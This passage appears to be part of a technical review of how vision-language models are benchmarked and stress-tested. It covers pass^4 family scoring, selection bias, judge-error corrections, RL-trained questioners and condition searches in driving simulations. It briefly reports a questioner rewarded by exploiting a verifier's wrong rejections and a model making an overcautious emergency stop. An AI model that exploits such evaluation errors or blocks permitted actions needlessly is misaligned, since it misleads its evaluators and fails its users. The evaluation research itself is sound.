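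The exam uses k = 4. If a model gets five of its six answers right, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, since any four answers include a right one. Its pass^4 is C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, or 33%, because 10 of the 15 possible sets of four include the wrong answer.

The pass^4 formula is correct on average but noisy for a single prompt. A model with a true success rate of 5/6 should get four in a row right (5/6)⁴ = 48% of the time. Its score may look too harsh when it gets five of six attempts right, but it will sometimes get all six right and score 100%, and sometimes get only four right and score 7%. Over many such prompts, its scores average 48%.

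The prompts come in families of four that test the same skill with different wording, details or pictures. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 answers, four per prompt, are right, and it equals the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. If the model gets five of six answers right on each prompt, each pass^4 score is 1/3 and family pass^4 is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. Family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, is then 100%.

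To write the questions, the team started from model mistakes shared on social media and identified 23 basic skills behind them. It kept a new question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed it at least once in four tries. Each variant had to pass a similar filter with seven models. Four people then tried every original question without tools, and the team kept the 251 families whose original question was solved by at least three of them. An audit removed 115 of these, mainly for ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. The final exam has 136 families, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

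Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. This table shows six of them at their highest tested reasoning effort:

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, mathematics and algorithms | Family pass^4, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
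| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest. Small differences in pass@1 become large when every answer must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of its shortfall came from refusals and cut-off answers, and counting these as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

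The human testers answered each original question once and were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher pass@1. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right, so these scores don't show that people are more reliable than the models.

On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got right on some of its six attempts but not all. The other half came from prompts that it got wrong all six times, which provide little training signal for reinforcement learning.

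Failing one prompt was only weakly linked to failing others in the same family. If a model's failures were independent, its family score would be about the fourth power of its average pass^4. For Gemini 4 Carbon that would be 0.938⁴ = 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 if prompts in a family fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together, was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models.

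Different models tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it across all models were wrong. The other three prompts had 11 wrong attempts in total. The trigger for a failure can therefore be much narrower than a skill such as "spatial reasoning". It might be a particular camera angle or a partly hidden object.

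### Visual errors and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes of the wrong answers. It attributed 73% to visual perception, including 31% to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounting. The 73% is high partly because 58% of the prompts contain images, but prompts with images also produced about twice as many wrong answers per prompt as those without. In 40% of the labelled cases, the answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element.

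Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with symbolic tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Across the 18 models, more effort added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score even fell, from 62.1% to 47.9%.

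Some reasoning helped Gemini 3.6 Flash on vision, but more did not. It scored 14.9% with reasoning turned off, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. This may be because a short check catches careless mistakes, while a longer one can't recover details that the model failed to extract from the image.

### What a picture implies

The gap between models and people is much larger in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 522 questions about 288 images and 234 videos. The questions concern what a scene implies but does not show, such as whether a diver can see a fish or what a person is about to do. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts as wrong if it misses any of the points required for that question.

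GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the highest of the 25 models tested, compared with 93.1% for people. Twenty of the models scored below 40%. The comparison dates from October 2026 and doesn't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Guo and colleagues also ran a blind control, in which GPT-6 Astra answered the same questions without the images and videos. It scored 6.6%. It got 67 questions right at least once in three attempts, mainly by guessing on questions with two possible answers, but got only four right every time. The control probably understates how much the model could score by guessing, because it was instructed not to guess. Still, the low score makes it unlikely that most of the model's 53.6% came from the wording of the questions.

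The team then had Claude Opus 5 label 8,573 failures from 24 models. In 53% of them the model misread something visible, in 41% it missed or misread something implied, and in 5% it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 73% in Humanity's First Exam. The most common single cause, "Missed the decisive cue" (21%), is part of the 41% here but might count as a perception error in another taxonomy.

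When five or more models failed a question, a median of 80% of their failures had the same cause label. Some of this agreement may come from the labelling method, since Claude Opus 5 chose each label from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and the question and reference answer were the same for every model.

To see whether tools would help, Guo and colleagues ran four models on 388 of the questions inside Claude Code or Codex, programs in which a model can write code to crop and enlarge an image or extract frames from a video. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, but the effect varied by cause:

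| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed the decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misread motion or sequence | 83 | 52 |
| Mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
| Misjudged a line of sight | 22 | 27 |
| All causes, including others | 944 | 759 |

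Overlap errors are mistakes about depth. For example, GPT-6 Astra was asked whether the letter T on a shop sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. It said yes because the two line up in the photograph, but they are at different distances from the camera. Tools fixed 24% of these errors, but about as many new ones appeared.

Enlarging a photograph reveals small details but adds no information about depth. Precise measurements can also make a wrong answer look better supported. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered three times that a falling light bulb would land behind a man. When it used tools, it measured the bulb's position in the image, drew a vertical line through it and wrongly concluded that the bulb would hit his head.

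Tools helped Claude Opus 5 the most overall, raising its score from 30.8% to 51.3%. With tools, it solved 112 questions it had failed without them, but it got 30 wrong that it had solved before. GPT-6 Astra rose from 54.4% to 59.3%, the best result with tools but far below the human score.

### Two smaller tests

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions that require looking back at the image repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting separate patches of grass. The team tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% both without the image and with the image but its reasoning turned off.

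When models had to find differences between two panels, they mostly reported none. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and raised no false alarms at three of its five effort levels. This bias is the opposite of LLaVA's on POPE, where it answered "yes" to nearly everything, and is a reason to report misses and false alarms separately. Coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the whole test, from 24.7% to 50.6%. All these models predate autumn 2026, and newer ones may do much better. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on family pass^4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%.

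*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 questions from students at the Swiss university EPFL, who had to find easy questions that leading chatbots failed in October 2025. The team tested 22 models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen, Gemma and Kimi families on the 43 questions that combine an image with a text answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 66.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 64.5% and GPT-5.5 with 58.7%. With so few questions, the standard errors are above six points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The benchmark also has no human baseline to confirm that the questions are easy.

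### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The scores on Humanity's First Exam and Blind-Spots-Bench are not estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use, because both tests consist of questions that some model had already failed. Let fᵢ be the probability that a model fails question i. Its ordinary failure rate is the average of fᵢ over the questions that users ask. If a filter keeps question i with probability sᵢ, the expected failure rate on the filtered test is

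(s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

This weights questions by how likely they are to pass the filter, and a filter for failures favours questions with a high fᵢ.

The size of the distortion depends on how the failures are distributed across questions. Suppose two models each fail 5% of ordinary questions. Model A has a 5% chance of failing any question, while Model B always fails the same 5% of questions and never fails the rest. For each model, a developer keeps the questions the model fails at least once in four tries, then retests the model on them. Model A still fails 5% of the time, because its earlier failures were bad luck, but Model B fails 100% of the time.

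Filtering can also bias comparisons between models. On the image questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.9%. Much of the gain is probably real progress, but the students chose questions that chatbots of Gemini 2.5 Pro's generation got wrong, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Humanity's First Exam largely avoids this problem, since 16 of the 18 models it tested came out after the team finished collecting questions.

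Selection affects the human scores too. People correctly answered 80.3% of the original candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam. After the team removed questions that fewer than three of the four testers had solved, and then flawed questions, the figure was 90.8%.

Reviewers for Humanity's Sixth Sense accepted only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions, so the test isn't a sample of ordinary questions. The review rules don't require a model to fail, but reviewers rejected questions on which people disagreed or whose answers were plainly visible. This raises human scores and probably lowers model scores.

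To estimate a failure rate in ordinary use, a developer needs a random sample of real requests, including the easy ones. This can take a lot of work when failures are rare, because a model that fails 1% of requests will fail only about ten in a sample of 1,000. Filtered tests provide many more hard cases for the same effort, so they are useful for comparing models and checking whether a repair worked.

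### Errors by the judge

A judge can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Let r be the share of wrong answers that it rejects and w the share of right answers that it also rejects. If the true failure rate is f, the measured rate is

measured rate = f × r + (1 − f) × w

which gives

f = (measured rate − w) / (r − w)

Santelmo and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and graded more than 100 responses by hand to check it. On text answers it agreed with people 96.6% of the time, and it showed no sign of favouring Google's models. If it errs equally often in both directions, then r = 0.966 and w = 0.034. Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured failure rate of 33.1% on image questions would then correspond to a true rate of 31.9%, a minor correction. But a measured rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of only 0.6%, so a judge that is accurate enough for a hard test can still be useless for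 measuring rare failures.

Humanity's First Exam is more exposed to this problem because one wrong verdict in 16 lowers the score of a whole family. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers, and Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the rejected ones and flagged 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct. If a judge wrongly rejected 0.3% of answers at random, even a perfect model would get a full set of 16 approved only 0.997¹⁶ = 95.3% of the time. Real judging errors probably cluster on a few awkward prompts and so affect fewer families. The review covered only rejected answers, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

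ActiveVision uses a program to compare each answer with the exact solution, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so it doesn't need a judge. This is consistent, but a count of 11 when the answer is 12 scores the same as any other wrong answer.

For Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the same answers from five models. Each pair of judges agreed on at least 96% of the answers, with kappa above 0.91, and all three ranked the five models in the same order. OpenAI's judge scored models 2.4 points lower on average than the other two. None clearly favoured models from its own company. But all three used the same reference answers and did not see the images or videos, so they can all make the same mistake when a reference answer is wrong, as many of POPE's labels were.

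## Finding failures by generating questions

Developers can measure a failure rate only for a condition that somebody has thought to test. For years people found these conditions by hand, and many still do. *WorldBench* (2026) rewrote each question until at least one leading model got it wrong. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) automated part of the search with a program called MultiMon. It looks for pairs of captions that CLIP, a widely used encoder of text and images, represents almost identically although their meanings differ, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then describes the patterns behind these pairs and writes new pairs for each pattern. It described 14 patterns, including ignored negation. Image generators made errors on 80% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from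 a baseline method.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to photographs. It used a second encoder, trained without text, to find pairs of photographs that CLIP confuses, but people still had to write the questions about them. Basappa and colleagues later reused these pairs.

*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had a model write the questions too. GPT-4V (a leading model at the time) and four weaker open models each described the same photograph. GPT-4V then used all the descriptions to write questions about details the weaker models had missed. After seeing the weaker models' answers, it wrote harder questions. A filter dropped every question that all four weaker models answered correctly, which left 24,347 questions about 919 photographs.

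The four models scored 54–59% on these two-choice questions, down from 83–91% on an older test. The filter caused some of that drop, because it removed questions that all four could answer. But two open models that weren't used to write or filter the questions also lost 12 and 15 points, and GPT-4V lost 11 points on questions it had written itself.

GPT-4V received the weaker models' answers but didn't learn from them, so its approach stayed the same from one photograph to the next. Later methods train the model that writes the questions.

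### Training a questioner

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use three models:

- **Questioner:** looks at a picture and writes questions about it. Training changes only this model.
- **Target:** answers the questions. Its parameters stay frozen.
- **Verifier:** sees the picture, the question and the answer, and judges both the question and the answer.

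In the main experiment, the questioner and the target both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the verifier was the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. The experiment used 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, which CHAIR and POPE also use.

The questioner writes two questions about each photograph, one after the other, so that the later one can avoid repeating the earlier one. The target answers both. The verifier then checks whether each question is valid, which means that it must:

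- be grammatical,
- stand alone and not combine several questions,
- require information from the picture,
- have one unambiguous answer.

Without these checks, a questioner rewarded for causing wrong answers could succeed by asking nonsense. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes the same danger for models that write mathematics problems, since a problem can look hard only because it is underspecified.

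The verifier also decides whether the target's answer is correct, and each question q gets the reward

R = λₛ × (δₘ + δₒ) × V × (1 − C) − λₚ × (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one. C is 1 if the target answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The factors λₛ and λₚ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The other two terms encourage diversity:

δₘ = 1 − the highest similarity between q and any earlier question about the same photograph that the target got wrong

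δₒ = 1 / (1 + the number of stored questions, across all photographs, with the same opening)

Similarity here is the cosine between two sentence vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A question's opening is its first two tokens, such as "How many".

As an illustration, set λₛ to 0.5 and λₚ to 1. Suppose the questioner asks "How many chairs are occupied?" and the target gets it wrong. If the most similar earlier failure has a similarity of 0.6, then δₘ = 0.4. If four stored questions began with "How many", then δₒ = 1/5 = 0.2, and

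R = 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) × 1 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 0.3

With 49 such questions in storage, δₒ would be 0.02 and the reward would be 0.21. An invalid question such as "Which chair is nicest?" has V = 0, so R = 0 − 1 = −1 whatever the target answers. A valid question that the target answers correctly gets a reward of 0.

Jain and colleagues then update the questioner with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Without the penalty for invalid questions, an invalid question and a correctly answered valid one would both get a reward of 0, so training would not favor the valid one. When the team removed the penalty, the share of valid questions fell from 83.4% to 75.8%.

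### Sorting the questions into skills

A developer can't do much with thousands of separate wrong answers, so Jain and colleagues group the questions by the skills they require:

1. A vision-language model looks at each valid question and its photograph and lists the basic skills needed to answer it.
2. A clustering program groups similar skill names, and a language model gives each group a label.
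3. A language model reads sample questions from each group and keeps, renames, merges or splits the group. This step also makes the labels consistent across the methods under comparison.
4. A language model combines the skills into broader meta-skills, such as spatial reasoning.

Skills with 20 or fewer questions don't count towards the total.

These labels describe what a question requires, which may differ from what went wrong. The trained questioner's questions required 3.3 skills on average, so one wrong answer typically counts against three or four skills. A high failure rate for "damage detection" could therefore come from questions in which the target answered about the wrong object.

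### What the trained questioner found

The team compared reinforcement learning with four other ways to produce questions. In the table, the failure rate is the share of valid questions that the target got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged whether each question was valid and whether the target's answer was correct.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Failure rate | Skills |
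|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing tests | 83.9% | 37.0% | 99 |
| Fine-tuned for five rounds on its own successful questions | 88.4% | 38.4% | 103 |
| Prompted with the ConMe method | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Fine-tuned on existing tests, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |

Reinforcement learning found more failures than any method without it, and it covered more skills when it started from the untrained questioner. The skill counts are less reliable than the failure rates because they depend on how a language model separates one skill from another. Another version of the paper's main table has the same failure rates but lists 131 skills for reinforcement learning and at most 94 for the other methods.

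Eleven skills appeared only with reinforcement learning, including damage detection (51% failure rate) and judging how connectors join (55%). Six more appeared only with the other methods. The target failed on those six 28% of the time on average, so the trained questioner seems to have missed some milder weaknesses.

Early in training, the questions were short and named an object directly. Later questions described the object by its position or texture, so the target had to work out which object it was before answering. Questions about counting and estimating quantities were common at first and then became rarer, while questions about anomalies appeared late.

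Jain and colleagues see the longer questions as a strength. One is about the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. But it's hard to see how this question passed a check meant to reject combined questions, and "south-west" has no clear meaning in a street-level photograph. A wrong answer might come from the wording as much as from poor vision. A developer could test this by asking about each relation separately.

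### Failure rate against diversity

Removing both diversity terms raised the failure rate from 47.6% to 66.7% and the share of valid questions from 83.4% to 89.7%, but the questioner came to rely on a few templates, such as "How many…". The variety of question openings, measured by their entropy, fell from 0.53 to 0.16, and the number of skills fell from 126 to 108. Restoring only the diversity term for meaning raised the number of skills to 118, but the variety of openings only to 0.19.

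This collapse is what one should expect from a search that maximises failures. Let p_c be the share of questions that test condition c, and f_c the target's failure rate on it. The overall failure rate is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

The overall failure rate F is highest when every question tests the condition with the highest failure rate f_c. Suppose a target model fails 70% of counting questions, 50% of questions about signs and 50% of questions about damage. A questioner that asks only about counting gets a failure rate of 70%. Dividing the questions equally lowers the rate to 57% but reveals three weaknesses instead of one. After a few hundred counting questions, the developer knows the failure rate for counting to within a few percentage points, so further examples add little.

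The number of questions per photograph involves a similar trade-off. Increasing it from one to four lowered the failure rate from 49.4% to 42.8% but raised the number of skills covered from 78 to 137. One question may suit a developer who wants training examples for a known weakness, while four are better for finding unknown weaknesses.

*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) keeps its questions varied by using a fixed list of 24 topics, such as colour and relative position, and eight styles, such as negation and hypothetical changes. Training compares only questions about the same photograph and topic, so the questioner can't gain by always choosing the hardest topic, although it may still overuse one style. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which uses failure discovery to choose training data, reserves part of its sampling for exploration.

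Xu and colleagues trained their questioner for four rounds against Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy on the questions fell from 86.6% to 65.5%. Further training kept lowering Qwen's accuracy, but the questions stopped getting harder for three other models and sometimes became easier, so the team kept the version from round four. The patterns they found included a tendency to answer "yes", a sharp loss of accuracy on counts above five, and errors on questions about how many cars there would be if 20 more were added.

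### Failures that persist in larger models

Jain and colleagues also ran the search against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Some skills had high failure rates in all three targets, while others improved sharply in the newest one:

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector connectivity | 65.1% | 61.1% | 52.8% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 68.8% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
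| Label detection | 61.3% | 54.1% | 50.4% |
| Selecting objects by attribute | 61.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Matching text to image content | 51.6% | 51.4% | 48.4% |
| Working out which object is meant | 56.5% | 59.3% | 17.2% |
| Adjacency | 50.5% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| Geometric measurement | 57.5% | 61.8% | 22.6% |

The last three skills barely changed or got worse between the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, then improved by more than 30 points in a newer-generation model nearly the same size as the 7-billion one. The newer generation's training or design probably explains the improvement better than size does.

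The measured failure rate also depends on the questioner's ability. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was 29.4% with a 3-billion-parameter questioner and 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the target is reliable, because the questioner may be weak.

All three targets are small open models from one family, so the rates don't apply to the leading models of late 2026. The search also took all its pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with few of the charts, documents and screenshots that many people give these models. Labels such as "waveform recognition" and "table row extraction" look odd for this collection, so a developer should read the questions behind them before planning a repair. Varying the scene itself, such as its lighting or weather, requires a different kind of search.

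### How judge errors inflate the count

Jain and colleagues collected five human annotations for each example in a sample of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. People agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 verdicts about validity and 75% of 1,200 verdicts about failure. The study supports the ranking of the methods, but the absolute failure rates remain uncertain. If the 25% disagreement on failure applies to the trained questioner, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 22.6% to 72.6%, compared with 47.6% based on Gemini's verdicts. The low end assumes that every disagreement is a right answer Gemini rejected, and the high end assumes that every disagreement is a wrong answer it accepted.

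Suppose instead that the judge errs equally often in both directions, rejecting 75% of wrong answers (r = 0.75) and 25% of right ones (w = 0.25). The earlier correction for judge errors then gives a true failure rate of (0.476 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 45.2%. This is close to the reported 47.6% because the two kinds of error almost cancel out, but only 0.452 × 0.75 / 0.476 = 71% of the reported failures are real.

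When the target model is more reliable, most of the reported failures can be false. At a measured failure rate of 29.4%, the true rate would be 8.8%. Out of 1,000 valid questions, the judge would report 66 real failures and 228 false ones, and would miss 22 real ones.

Training can amplify these errors, because the questioner is rewarded whenever the verifier wrongly rejects a right answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that training can also amplify the opposite error, in which a judge accepts wrong answers. Training text models to solve mathematics problems against a judge that had no reference answers raised the share of answers the judge accepted from about 72% to 94%, in a setting that kept accuracy low.

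A judge can also be too lenient. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows judges giving high scores to fluent answers with wrong counts, colours or positions. If the verifier accepts such an answer, the questioner gets no reward for exposing a real weakness and learns to avoid such questions. The risk could be greater when the verifier and the target come from the same family, as they did here, because they may misread the same details.

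Using a different judge for the final evaluation, as Jain and colleagues did, helps only if that judge doesn't share the verifier's errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that the same judge rejected almost all the errors it had previously accepted when it had to answer the question itself before scoring the answer it was shown. Using a stronger or more diverse judge did not solve the problem.

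Some methods take the facts about a scene from a structured record. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) generates videos by running programs, so a program can also check the questions and answers. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) bases its questions on a scene graph, which lists the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. This method can also ask follow-up questions that challenge the target's earlier claims. Both methods are limited to what the program or graph describes.

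### Auditing a sample

The simplest way to audit the reported failures is to have a person check a random sample. For each one, the person looks at the picture, decides whether the question has one clear answer, and writes that answer down before seeing the target model's answer. Suppose a search reports 1,000 failures and the person confirms 70 out of a sample of 100. The estimate is then 700 real failures, with a 95% interval of about 610 to 790.

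This audit can't reveal failures that the judge missed. To estimate the target's failure rate on valid questions, the person also has to check a sample of the answers that the judge accepted:

f = measured rate × share of rejected answers that are really wrong + (1 − measured rate) × share of accepted answers that are really wrong

If the measured rate is 47.6%, and people find that 70% of the rejected answers and 20% of the accepted ones are wrong, then f = 0.476 × 0.70 + 0.524 × 0.20 ≈ 44%. Santelmo and colleagues checked their judge on roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers. This gives a reasonable sample of both verdicts, but the raw agreement on such a sample may differ from the judge's agreement on the full test.

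An inaccurate judge makes the audit expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of a corrected rate when people label separate samples of wrong and right answers to estimate r and w. With a very large test set and samples of m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers, the variance is approximately

[f² × r(1 − r)/m₀ + (1 − f)² × w(1 − w)/m₁] / (r − w)²

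For the judge with r = 0.75 and w = 0.25, 100 labels of each kind give a 95% interval of about ±12 points when the true rate is near 45%. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes nearly 1,200 labels in total. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more labels of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

A sample labelled for one target may not suit another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared judges' verdicts on two text models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, r − w was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Because the correction divides by r − w, a value of 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. Using one calibration sample for both models led to the confident but false conclusion that the worse model was better. Anyone comparing two targets,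 or the same target before and after a repair, should therefore audit each separately.

People can also check doubtful verdicts while the search is running. Xu and colleagues ask GPT-4o for each verdict five times and accept it only if at least four of the five agree, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.90. A person judges the rest. Human annotators agreed with 88% of the confident verdicts and 61% of the others, so people review the cases where GPT-4o is less reliable. Some confident verdicts are still disputed, and only a random audit of the confident verdicts would show whether their errors overcount or undercount failures.

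## Finding failures by searching combinations of conditions

A program that writes questions about existing photographs can test a model on a barrier in fog only if somebody has photographed one. Developers can avoid this limit by describing scenes with named conditions, such as fog, a barrier far ahead or a child near an electrical outlet. They use software to create images that satisfy a chosen set of conditions, and search for the sets that make the model fail. The conditions give a readable description of each failure. Because they also specify what is in the image, simple rules can supply the right answer.

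The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and each test requires a new image and a call to the model. The search therefore has to use the results of a small number of tests to choose which combinations to try next.

### An early search with reinforcement learning

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, treated the search for failures across combinations of conditions as a reinforcement learning problem. They tested three image classifiers, two text summarisers and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, but no models that answer questions about images.

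Their definition of failure covers all of these. Let y be the model's output, y_human the output a person would expect, and m a function that scores outputs. The model fails under conditions C if

Δ(m(y_human), m(y) | C) > ε

where Δ, the discrepancy, measures the difference between the two scores and ε is the tolerance. For a summariser, for instance, m can measure how many phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

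The search uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. In state s (say, a photograph), the value of action a (say, darkening it) is

Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is higher when the target fails. The second term is the value of the best next action a′ on the altered photograph s′. γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

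Sagar and colleagues ran the search at two scales. The coarse search can jump to any combination of changes, such as one of 125 mixes of rotation, darkness and saturation. An engineer then picks a region that looks interesting, and the fine search moves through it in small steps. The fine search loses some reward for each step, so it learns to find the smallest change that causes a failure. The search network found 499 failures in AlexNet, an old classifier, while random search and several simpler strategies found at most 44. It found 109 in the more accurate EfficientNet, while the other methods found at most 22.

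A person then looks at a map of the failures and chooses one to four to fix, using knowledge that the search lacks. The developer of a car for a tropical city, for example, can ignore failures in snow. The team fine-tuned each model on the chosen failures and searched again. Stable Diffusion had produced 1.65 images of men for every image of a woman on the relevant prompts, and fine-tuning lowered this to 1.16. Its most common failure changed from a "distinct" artist in a research center to a "distinct" scientist in a corporate office, so the search is worth repeating after a repair.

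### Driving and household scenes

In May 2026, Chaudhary and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language models with a program called Revelio. It looks for sets of conditions that meet their definition of a failure mode, with a threshold of 60%.

The 30 driving conditions include obstacles, pedestrians, traffic lights, weather and two simulated towns. "Near" means 2–4 metres ahead and "far" means 15–25 metres ahead. After a set of rules excludes impossible combinations, the driving simulator CARLA renders the scene. The model is told that it is driving at 15 miles per hour and must choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. The most urgent condition determines the right answer, so an obstacle in the lane overrides a green light. To check the rules for determining the right answer, the team simulated the models' choices in 200 scenes, and the outcomes always agreed with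 the rules.

For household robots, the team defined 33 conditions, such as a tipped glass or a running child. An image generator draws the scene, and the model answers a question such as whether the child is at risk of being cut.

Chaudhary and colleagues compared random search with two kinds of guided search. Each search could make 1,000 calls to the target model. At five images per set, this covers 200 sets, or about one in five million of the possible driving sets. A set counts as a failure mode if the model gets at least three of the five images wrong.

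Beam search starts with single conditions, keeps the five most promising, adds one more condition to each and repeats, up to five conditions per set. To avoid keeping five near-copies, it also favours sets that differ from each other, as measured by the Jaccard distance:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (conditions in both A and B) / (conditions in A or B)

For {far barrier, fog} and {far barrier, rain}, one condition out of three is shared, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

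The other method uses half its budget on beam search and then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the failure rate of every untested set and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To choose the next set, the program draws one random version of the predictions, varying the uncertain ones most, and tests the set with the highest rate in that version. It then updates the model with the result. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, mostly tests sets with high predicted failure rates but occasionally tests one whose prediction is very uncertain.

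The Gaussian process treats two sets as similar if they share many conditions. This is equivalent to giving each condition a weight and adding up the weights, so the model can't represent two conditions that are harmless apart and cause failures only together. A more flexible version can, but it found fewer failure modes in driving (5.5% of the sets tested, compared with 10.5%). This may be because two hundred sets are too few to learn which conditions interact.

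The next table gives the driving results. The middle columns show the share of tested sets that reached the threshold. For the last column, the team tested each of the ten worst sets from the Gaussian process search on 20 new images.

| Model | Random | Beam search | Gaussian process | Failure rate on fresh images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 96.0% |
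| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% | 100.0% |

The driving failures are repeatable. Some were dangerous, as when Qwen3-VL mistook a dumpster in the lane for one on the sidewalk and drove on because the light was green. Others were overcautious, as when Claude Sonnet made an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. Gemini's failure share under the Gaussian process search fell from 18.5% at the minimal thinking setting to 9.0% at the highest.

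However, the number of failure modes overstates the number of separate weaknesses. Gemini's top five failure modes at medium thinking all combined distant debris with the second simulated town, and four of them only added another condition to that pair. A developer can remove the conditions one at a time and re-test to see which ones matter.

### False discoveries from small samples

Five images are too few to establish a failure rate. Consider a set on which the model really fails 30% of the time, half the threshold. It still passes if three or more of the five images go wrong, which has a probability of

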